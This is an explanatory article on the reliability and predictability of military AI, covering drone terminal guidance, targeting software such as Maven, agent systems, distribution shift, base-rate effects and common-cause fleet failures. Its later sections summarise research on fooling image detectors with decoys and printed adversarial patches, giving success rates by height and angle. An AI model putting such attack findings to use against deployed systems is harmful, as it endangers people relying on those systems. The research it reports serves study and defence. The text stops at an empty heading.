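# Reliability and predictability of AI systems in combat, and the risk of failure across whole fleets

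## What do reliability and predictability mean for an AI system used in war?

Militaries use artificial intelligence to find targets, to steer drones in the last seconds of flight and to prepare decisions for commanders. Much of this software is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Engineers and commanders use two properties, reliability and predictability, to judge whether they can depend on such a system. Reliability is roughly how often the system does what they need, and predictability is roughly how well they can foretell what it will do, especially when it will go wrong. Both are harder to achieve in war than in most civilian uses. Conditions change fast, an enemy wants the system to fail, and a mistake can kill civilians or lead to fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces. Many machines also run the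 same software, so a flaw in one may be in all of them.

### The systems in use

"AI" is a loose term that covers many kinds of military system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind often do not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. In late 2026, most of the discussion is about drones, targeting software and, more recently, software agents.

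Drones use learned image recognition for terminal guidance, in which an onboard computer flies the final stretch to the target. They do so in large part because a small attack drone normally depends on a radio link to its pilot, and jamming can cut that link just when the drone needs it. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the software as a computing system that compares the camera's images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not understand the situation the way a pilot does. One such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, hands control to its computer for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units already use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

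Ukraine and Russia are both quickly increasing their use of AI-guided drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026, but doesn't give the starting number. It adds that a person still decides on each strike. In October 2026, an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that dozens of Russian Molniya attack drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector could navigate by landmarks and find targets without constant contact with an operator, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. These systems are still far from dependable. Automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to the analyst Rob Lee, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

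Targeting software is one kind of decision-support system, a class of software that proposes targets, assessments or plans for a person to approve. The best known is the US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Maven gathers data from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024). Image-recognition models then search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, by factors such as time, distance and fuel, and the user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

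Maven is no longer used only by specialists. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official there credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In October, a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

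The newest systems are agents, which are language models with tools, a memory and a control loop that lets them work through a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. Other defence offices are letting staff build their own agents. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network called keeping track of how every agent performs a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

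### Defining the terms

Learning and autonomy are separate matters. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and it need not have learned anything. Israel's Harpy, a munition of the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, is an example. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider older weapons of this sort predictable because their tracking functions are simple. Maven, by contrast, has learned a great deal but fires nothing by itself. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees, and describe a shift since then from hand-written rules to training on data. An engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do, but a learned system's behaviour depends on a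 very large set of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how the system will treat a new image.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, for a stated time, under stated conditions. A reliability figure means very little without those conditions. In the Ukrainian ministry's large trial of guidance modules, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven makers passed, which required two hits in at most three attempts. The trial defined the task clearly, but a pass doesn't establish how likely a module is to hit its target. A module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time passes about 78% of the time. The scenario the ministry published also doesn't mention smoke, darkness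 or decoys.

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which tests or experience have shown that it works. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions change. Engineers call a system with little robustness brittle, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress that a brittle system's performance can decline rapidly even after changes that a person would expect not to matter.

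Predictability is how well an operator can anticipate what a system will do, including when it will fail. It is easy to confuse with reliability, so a made-up case helps.

Suppose two target-recognition systems each fly 1,000 missions, 100 of them in fog. System A is right 99% of the time, and its ten errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. System B is right 95% of the time, and all fifty of its errors come in fog, where it is wrong on half its missions. A is more accurate overall, but a commander who knows about the fog problem can ground B in fog, and B then flies the other 900 missions without an error. The commander can't avoid A's errors this way, because there is no way to tell which ten or so missions in a thousand will go wrong.

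A is more reliable over the whole year, and it is more robust because fog doesn't affect it. B is more predictable, and it is also more reliable in clear air, its operating envelope. Which system a military should choose depends on the war. If its forces have to fight in fog, B is useless on those days, and an enemy who learns of this weakness will use smoke. B's advantage also disappears if nobody has noticed that its errors occur in fog. Predictability therefore depends on what the operators know as well as on the machine.

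An AI agent may also behave differently on two runs of the same task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and behavioural stability as separate things to test. An agent that stores memories changes somewhat after it is tested, even if nobody has announced a change, so testing before deployment can establish less.

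### Predicting and correcting

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives one reason why predictability matters as well as reliability. Scharre treats predictability as part of how a person keeps control of a machine that acts without waiting for instructions. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave where it will be used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and so use it only where it will do well. The operator must also be able to correct the system if it stops behaving as intended.

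On this account, a failure is a loss of effective control. Software bugs and malfunctions can cause one, but so can hacking, a change in the surroundings or operator error. A drone whose software runs as designed has still failed if it attacks a vehicle that its operator did not mean to attack.

The ability to predict a system's behaviour can partly make up for an inability to correct it, and vice versa. Scharre's example is a thermostat that runs for days in an empty house. Nobody can correct it until they come home, but few people mind, because its behaviour is easy to predict and the likely damage is small. System A above is in a much worse position, because nobody can predict its errors and so somebody has to be there to catch them.

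Whether somebody can depends on the person's role, and Scharre describes three levels of human involvement:

- With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. By the official descriptions, Maven and Agent Network leave the decision to strike with a person in this way.
- With a human *on the loop*, the machine carries on unless its supervisor halts it. The supervisor needs time to notice the problem, understand it and act, and a slow communications link adds to the delay.
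- With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. A Russian drone with an experimental targeting system, which killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, probably belongs here. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relayed the case from the New York Times.

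The levels describe tasks better than whole machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that one munition may switch between modes that do and don't need a person's authorisation. Similarly, with terminal guidance, a pilot who picks out a truck is in the loop for that choice. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. Errors have more time to develop on longer flights. An expert told UNN, in an interview about jamming, that a drone that develops an error while flying 200 kilometres on its own could threaten friendly forces or civilians.

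Scharre regards the person in the loop as a natural fail-safe who can stop a faulty weapon after one bad engagement. This limits the system's damage potential, the harm it can do before someone corrects it or it stops. The argument holds only if the person can recognise the error. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a blurred shape may have little besides the shape itself to judge by. There are also fewer analysts to check. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a US Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

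### Why average accuracy says little about risk

Scharre defines a system's risk in terms of both the probability of a failure and its consequences. Developers often report a narrower measure, accuracy, which is the share of cases the system gets right. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a system that mistakes a tank for a tree may have the same accuracy as one that mistakes a bus for a tank, although only the second error is likely to get the bus's passengers killed. Risk also depends on the setting. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is far less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians.

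Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It flags 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half of its proposed targets are wrong despite its 99% accuracy. Epic Fury's 13,000 targets over 38 days come to about 340 a day. At hypothetical error rates of 1% and 5%, 130 and 650 of those targets, respectively, would have been wrong. An agent's decisions form a chain in which, as Richard and colleagues note, each output becomes the next input. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs an earlier mistake, completes a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time.

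Accuracy also doesn't measure whether failures happen singly or together. If a hundred drones each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, one fails on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If every failure instead comes from a flaw that all hundred share, such as a bad software update, the average is still one failure a day, but the whole fleet fails on one day in a hundred and no drones fail on the other 99. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Scharre saw it as one of the gravest dangers of autonomous weapons, since large numbers of the same type could attack friendly forces simultaneously. Decision-support systems can also depend on a shared component. According to CSIS, Maven's language-model features had all run on Anthropic's models, and after a dispute with the company a senior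 Pentagon official promised never again to rely on a single model.

One question is how likely a single system is to fail in a real battle, against an enemy trying to make it fail, and whether anyone can stop it in time. A separate question is how likely many systems are to fail together, either because they share a flaw or because one passes its error to the next. Each drone in the example is 99% reliable whether or not the failures are independent, so testing the drones one at a time, on separate days, could confirm that figure without revealing that a single flaw can make all hundred fail together.

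## Why do learned systems fail in conditions they were not trained for?

Learned systems often do much worse outside the conditions in which engineers tested them, and the reason lies in how they learn.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as "tank", "truck" and "bus". To build one, engineers label thousands of pictures. The classifier guesses the label for each picture, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to bring its guess closer to the correct label. After many rounds, the guesses match the labels well. But nobody has given the classifier a definition of a tank, so it relies on whatever patterns in the pixels go with the label "tank" in that particular collection.

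Some of the patterns a classifier learns, such as the outline of a turret, hold almost everywhere, but others are accidents of how the training pictures were collected. Suppose photographers took most of the tank pictures at a desert range around noon and most of the truck pictures on city roads. Sand and short shadows would then predict "tank" nearly as well as a turret does, and the classifier may come to depend on them. Testing usually won't reveal this, because engineers normally test on pictures set aside from the same collection, with the same sand and shadows.

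The training data come from a joint probability distribution, P(x, y), where x is the picture and y is the correct label. Training makes the average error small over that distribution but does not guarantee a small error over any other. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The inputs may look different, the categories may become more or less common, or the same input may come to mean something else, and all three can happen at once in a battle.

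Militaries can't collect data from the next war in advance. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that can't be anticipated.

### Changed inputs

Snow hides a tank's edges and makes a dark tank look pale against pale ground, and smoke hides part of the scene. The correct label is still "tank", but the image no longer resembles anything in the training data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned mostly from desert scenes and struggles in jungle, though this is an illustration, not a test result.

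In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target recogniser that had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, it was right only about 25% of the time when the testers used it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's article on the test, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes the change as subtle, as it would be to a person. The testers changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. One test of one experimental program also can't establish how often such failures happen.

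More varied training images help with this kind of shift, but only if someone anticipates the variation. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical case in which software mistakes a cluster of warm radiators, picked up by an infrared sensor, for people. Unless testers had happened to see this error, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

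### Changed base rates

Even if targets look the same as before, a detector can become much less useful when the base rate falls, meaning that targets make up a smaller share of the objects it examines. Half the alarms from the 99% accurate detector described earlier were wrong because only 1 in 100 of the objects it examined was a target.

Take a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of other objects that don't. The detector examines 10,000 objects:

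| | Half are targets | 1 in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| True alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. False alarms outnumber correct ones in the second column because 5% of a very large number of harmless objects is more than 95% of a small number of targets. The share of alarms that are correct is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the base rate.

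For 95% of its alarms to be correct in the second column, the detector could raise only five false alarms among the 9,900 other objects. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2,000. Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the detector reports a target, but then it misses more real targets. Checking all 590 alarms with a second detector that has the same error rates would raise the correct share to about 78%, if the two detectors' errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent if both detectors were using the same blurred picture.

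The base rate of targets can change a lot during a war. Most vehicles in an armoured column on an open road are targets. A month later, the survivors may be hiding in a town among thousands of parked cars, and every vehicle the attackers destroy lowers the base rate further. Trials tend to have high base rates. In the Ukrainian ministry's trial of guidance modules, for example, each drone had a vehicle to find. A low base rate matters less when a pilot has already picked out the truck and the software only has to follow it, and it matters most when a drone searches a wide area by itself.

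### Changed meaning

Suppose an army runs short of trucks and begins to carry ammunition in ordinary delivery vans. From the air, these vans look the same as vans carrying bread. The label "civilian" used to be almost always right for a picture of such a van, but now it is sometimes wrong. Statisticians describe this as a change in P(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture.

Sharper cameras and more pictures of vans don't solve this problem, because the difference lies in where the van came from, who is driving it and what people loaded into it, which the picture doesn't show. If the engineers respond by relabelling vans as military, the classifier will flag the bread vans too. Military vehicles can also end up carrying civilians, as when people flee in an abandoned army truck. A human analyst has the same difficulty with the image, but can ask for other intelligence or decide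 to wait.

### Why stated confidence is a poor warning

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and it would be convenient if this number fell whenever conditions became unfamiliar. Often it doesn't.

A typical classifier has to choose among the categories it knows, even when a picture fits none of them. It computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a classifier with the categories "tank", "truck" and "bus" receives a picture of a combine harvester, which is a large metal machine with a long pipe sticking out, the tank score might be 5, the truck score 1 and the bus score 0. The standard conversion raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "tank" about 98%. That percentage measures how far "tank" is ahead of the other two categories, not how much the picture resembles the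 training pictures. Something similar may explain a sales video described by Popular Science, in which a walking person and a tree were marked as identical targets while a company executive praised the algorithm's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

A model is calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence, and likewise for other levels. Engineers can check and correct calibration, but they do so on data from known conditions, and a model can lose its calibration when conditions change. In the base-rate example, 95% is the correct confidence for an alarm when half the objects are targets, but it is far too high when targets are so rare that only 16% of alarms are right. An engineer who knew the new base rate could correct for this, but in a battle nobody knows it with much precision.

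The Air Force recogniser was right about 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was 90%. Daniel Simpson, the general who described the test, was troubled more by the high confidence than by the low accuracy. Military Times quotes him as saying, "It was confidently wrong." A rule such as "attack only above 85% confidence" would have allowed attacks based on these errors. Engineers also build separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which do not rely on the classifier's confidence score.

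### Agents that vary from run to run

An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture. The language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

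Even then, some variation remains. Computers round off their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on how the chips schedule the work and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the agent's later steps all build on that choice. An officer who asks for strike options twice could therefore get two different lists, even with the same question and the same intelligence.

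Longer tasks make this worse. The 61% chance of completing a 50-step task without error, mentioned earlier, is 0.99 to the power 50. This assumes that the agent is right 99% of the time at each step, that errors are independent and that none are corrected. On the same assumptions, the chance drops to 13% for 200 steps. To have a 95% chance of finishing 50 steps without error, an agent would need to be right 99.9% of the time at each step.

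Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. An agent that caught and repaired half of its errors would complete about 78% of the 50-step tasks. Errors may also cluster in a few runs, leaving more of the other runs free of errors. Clustered errors can be hard to spot, though. If an agent misreads a grid reference at step three, it may then fetch images of the wrong village, find a vehicle there and rank the nearest aircraft, all without a further mistake. Someone who checks only the last few steps would find nothing wrong.

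### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Language models have become far more capable since 2024. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether these problems are going away as a result, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They released the study in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

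Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks: 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from a test called τ-bench. The agents attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of the agents' tool calls. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its work.

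From this they calculated twelve measures along four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rephrases the request.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. This is narrower than an operator's ability to anticipate what a system will do.
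- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks its rules with how serious the violations are. The researchers kept it out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on the customer-service cases and barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Across both sets, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.69 to 0.87.

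These two ranges probably exaggerate the gap. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, so even weak ones began with a high reliability score and had little room to improve. Reliability and accuracy tend to go together, as the four most reliable agents were also the four most accurate.

The detailed scores are more worrying than the total. For each task, the researchers calculated outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can score high by repeatedly failing the same tasks, as the least accurate agent on GAIA did. It was 12.9% accurate and scored 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent (79.2%), according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page.

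Stated confidence improved on average, but it often gave little help in finding the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which fifth of the tasks failed. To measure this, the researchers paired successful tasks with failed ones and counted how often the agent had reported more confidence in the success. Guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.54. With a score that close to guessing, a person has to check everything, as with System A in the earlier example.

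Some agents also lost more than a quarter of their accuracy on GAIA when the researchers rewrote the instructions in the casual, error-prone style of real users. Officers under fire also write untidy requests. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than small ones, but they were often less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons they might be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. The pattern of the remaining errors may stop mattering if accuracy becomes high enough, although they think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. A straight line through their early results would also reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will be linear because they expect each tenfold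 cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

None of the tasks was military, and the researchers deliberately left out attacks by an adversary. They also used only one software framework for each set of tasks, and the results don't cover the stronger models released since May 2026. A military buyer therefore can't use the scores to work out a failure rate for a system like Agent Network. But the scores are a good reason to ask for tests with repeated runs and reworded orders, and not to accept a single accuracy figure.

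### What self-driving cars add

Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures. Companies that run self-driving cars on public roads in the United States have to report crashes, so their reports are one of the better sources on how learned systems fail outside the laboratory. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses these reports in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) to consider what might go wrong with AI in weapons.

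Crashes in California in 2023 fell into four groups:

| Type of failure | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and another car hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole or a gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake: the car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path | 7% | Yes |

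Developers had not foreseen the types of crash that made up 83% of the total, and these types emerged only once the cars were on real roads. The largest group, at 50%, is described as "possible" false detections because Cummings infers them from a pattern of sudden braking and rear-end collisions. Human drivers are also struck from behind, at a rate of around 30%, so some of these crashes may have had ordinary causes. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though shadows and low sun are suspected. The figures are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they don't show how dangerous the cars were overall.

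Her main example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where none of its sensors could detect her. Its software then pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but here it made her injuries much worse.

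The comparison between self-driving cars and weapons holds best for perception. Both cars and drones use neural networks to interpret camera images, and both meet scenes their developers didn't anticipate. But a false detection is much more serious in a weapon, because a drone may attack in response, while a car would brake. A car can also usually stop and wait for help, and Cummings points out that remote staff assist all of the self-driving fleets. A munition on its final approach can't stop or get help. Cars also drive the same streets every day, so their makers can learn from each crash, and other road users aren't trying to deceive them.

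In other respects, a weapon's task is easier than a car's. A commander can restrict a drone to a few minutes' flight over a stretch of front with no civilians in it, but a car company can't clear a city of pedestrians. It would be a mistake to apply the percentages to weapons, but the broader finding does apply, which is that developers failed to predict most of the ways their systems would fail, despite years of work and billions of dollars. Cummings also makes strong claims about generative AI, such as that it can't reason reliably about space or do mathematics. These claims rest on tests of models like GPT-4, which are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to present systems.

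### Systems that keep learning

One response to distribution shift is to let the system learn from the new conditions. Most fielded systems are static, meaning their parameters stay fixed after training. A continual-learning system keeps adjusting its parameters as new data arrive. After a week of snow, such a system might recognise snow-covered tanks that a static one would still miss.

The drawback, as with agents that store memories, is that the system in the field is no longer the one the testers examined. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, points out that certification covers a system under specified conditions at a particular time, so it becomes less meaningful as the system changes.

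Training a system for one set of conditions can make it worse in others, because it uses the same internal numbers for every kind of scene. An adjustment that improves results in snow may worsen them on bare ground, and nobody will notice until the snow melts. Engineers call the extreme form of this problem catastrophic forgetting.

Learning in the field is also difficult because a drone over enemy territory rarely receives the correct labels that people supplied during training. If it treats its own past decisions as correct, it will train on its mistakes. For example, if it classes a farm vehicle as a rocket launcher and nobody corrects it, the update makes it more likely to repeat the error, and with more confidence. An enemy who understands this could deliberately feed the system misleading examples.

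Areej's example of an adaptive weapon that learns to attack a civilian vehicle is hypothetical, and Areej states that the recent drone attacks in Ukraine described in the commentary did not involve learning on the battlefield. A military can also update a model without letting it learn in combat, by collecting data from the front, retraining the model at home and testing the new version before deploying it. This gives testers a fixed version to examine, but the fleet keeps using the old one until they finish, while conditions at the front continue to change.

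## How can an enemy make a learned system fail?

Snow, fog and shadows cause errors by accident. In war, an opponent also looks for a system's errors and tries to cause them, so a failure rate measured in peacetime may be a poor predictor of the rate in combat.

Suppose a recogniser misses one vehicle in 100 during tests, and every vehicle it misses has a tarpaulin draped over the bonnet. The error is rare only because tarpaulins are rare in the tests. If the enemy finds out, half its crews cover their bonnets the same way, and the trick works 80% of the time, the same software will miss 40% of the enemy's vehicles.

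In general, the miss rate is qr + (1 − q)p, where q is the share of vehicles using the trick, r is how often the trick works, and p is the miss rate for other vehicles. In this example, p is zero and q was only 1.25% in the tests, but the enemy chooses q in battle.

Scharre contrasts weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, where everyone involved is trying to make the system work safely. Methods of interfering with a weapon vary widely in how well they work and how much evidence there is from real wars.

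### Decoys and camouflage

An enemy can hide its real targets so that a detector misses them, or it can add decoys. Decoys lower the share of alarms that are correct, just as a fall in the base rate does. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 real vehicles and raises no false alarms. If the enemy then puts out 300 decoys and the detector mistakes 200 of them for real vehicles, only 95 of its 295 alarms, about a third, are correct. The force using the detector wastes munitions or analysts' time on the rest. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research institute RAND, notes that enough false alarms could force a military to ignore the software.

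The best-known field example comes from Engels air base in Russia, where satellite pictures from August 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers. Schuyler Moore, a senior US military technologist, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching missiles, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reports the same remarks but describes this only as the likely aim. Russia also repainted Black Sea Fleet warships to break up their outlines. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* says this was very likely a response to the Storm Shadow missile.

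These cases are good evidence that Russia tried to deceive image-matching weapons, but they don't show whether it succeeded. They are also indirect evidence about learned systems, because a missile can compare a scene with stored pictures without using machine learning.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is something an opponent places or sends to make a learned system make a mistake. The term usually refers to patterns that an attacker has computed, which may look like meaningless coloured blotches to a person. Matt Turek, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

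In this method, an attacker keeps the numbers inside the classifier fixed and adjusts the picture to make the classifier's errors larger, whereas training adjusts those numbers to make the errors smaller. In both cases, calculus shows which small changes have the most effect.

Attackers who lack a copy of the classifier can build a substitute to work on, because a pattern that fools one model often fools another. Zhang and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps, using a simple classifier that sorted small photographs correctly 73% of the time. Their attack cut its accuracy to 8% when they had complete knowledge of the classifier, and to 18% when they had no knowledge of its design or training data.

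These attacks used a computer to alter every pixel, which an army can't do to images from a camera it doesn't control. An army that broke into the network could do it, but could also do damage in simpler ways. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise concludes that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI are often more practical than mathematical ones for attackers with access. An attacker without access has to print or paint the pattern, which may not work once a camera records it.

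### How printed patterns perform outdoors

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep with one or more printed patches around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They knew everything about the three detectors they attacked. Inserting the patches into images by computer reduced detection almost to zero. The printed patches also caused errors at low heights, such as detecting one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera couldn't resolve the pattern.

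They also calculated that even if a patch works 99% of the time, the detector would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, or in one video frame out of 100 at about 30 frames a second. This is probably too optimistic about the detector, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A patch that works in one frame will tend to work in the next, so its failures may come in clusters a long way apart.

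More recent experiments had some success from higher up. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three real cars. From 40 metres up, the detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. From 60 metres, it fell to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car and the light. Strips on the ground around the car had worked better than a roof patch in simulation but worked worse outdoors, perhaps because small errors in placing them spoil the effect. Woo and Lee also knew which detector they had to fool, an older model called YOLOv3. They measured its confidence rather than how many cars it missed, and a car detected at a third of the normal confidence may still set off an alarm.

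The least encouraging result for attackers comes from Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They restricted their decals to colours their printer could reproduce and to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle. In simulation, against a model they knew and with the camera pointing nearly straight down, the decals succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera tilted, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, and all 21 attempts at equivalent heights failed. The decals might still work some of the time. Even if the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 attempts in a row would fail 5% of the time, and the comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%.

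An effective decal is hard to design partly because it has to work on many vehicles, from many angles. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, every one succeeded, but a single pattern for all vehicles succeeded on only 42% of the same images. Success varied even more with the target model, from 1% to 88% at similar viewing angles. Against object detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any object of that size on the roof, whatever its pattern. Studies that don't also test a plain sheet may therefore overstate the effect of their patterns.

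Covering the whole target seems to work better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car had success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors, lower than in simulation. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a printed shirt and trousers that remained effective when a drone filmed the wearer. That method's scores against eight detectors ranged from 40 to 96, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the detector, and an army in the field often won't know which one it faces.

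Printed patterns therefore look like a real but unreliable threat at a few tens of metres and a weak one against distant surveillance. They might also have little time to work, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 30 metres in about one second, long after it has locked on.

### False signals and jamming

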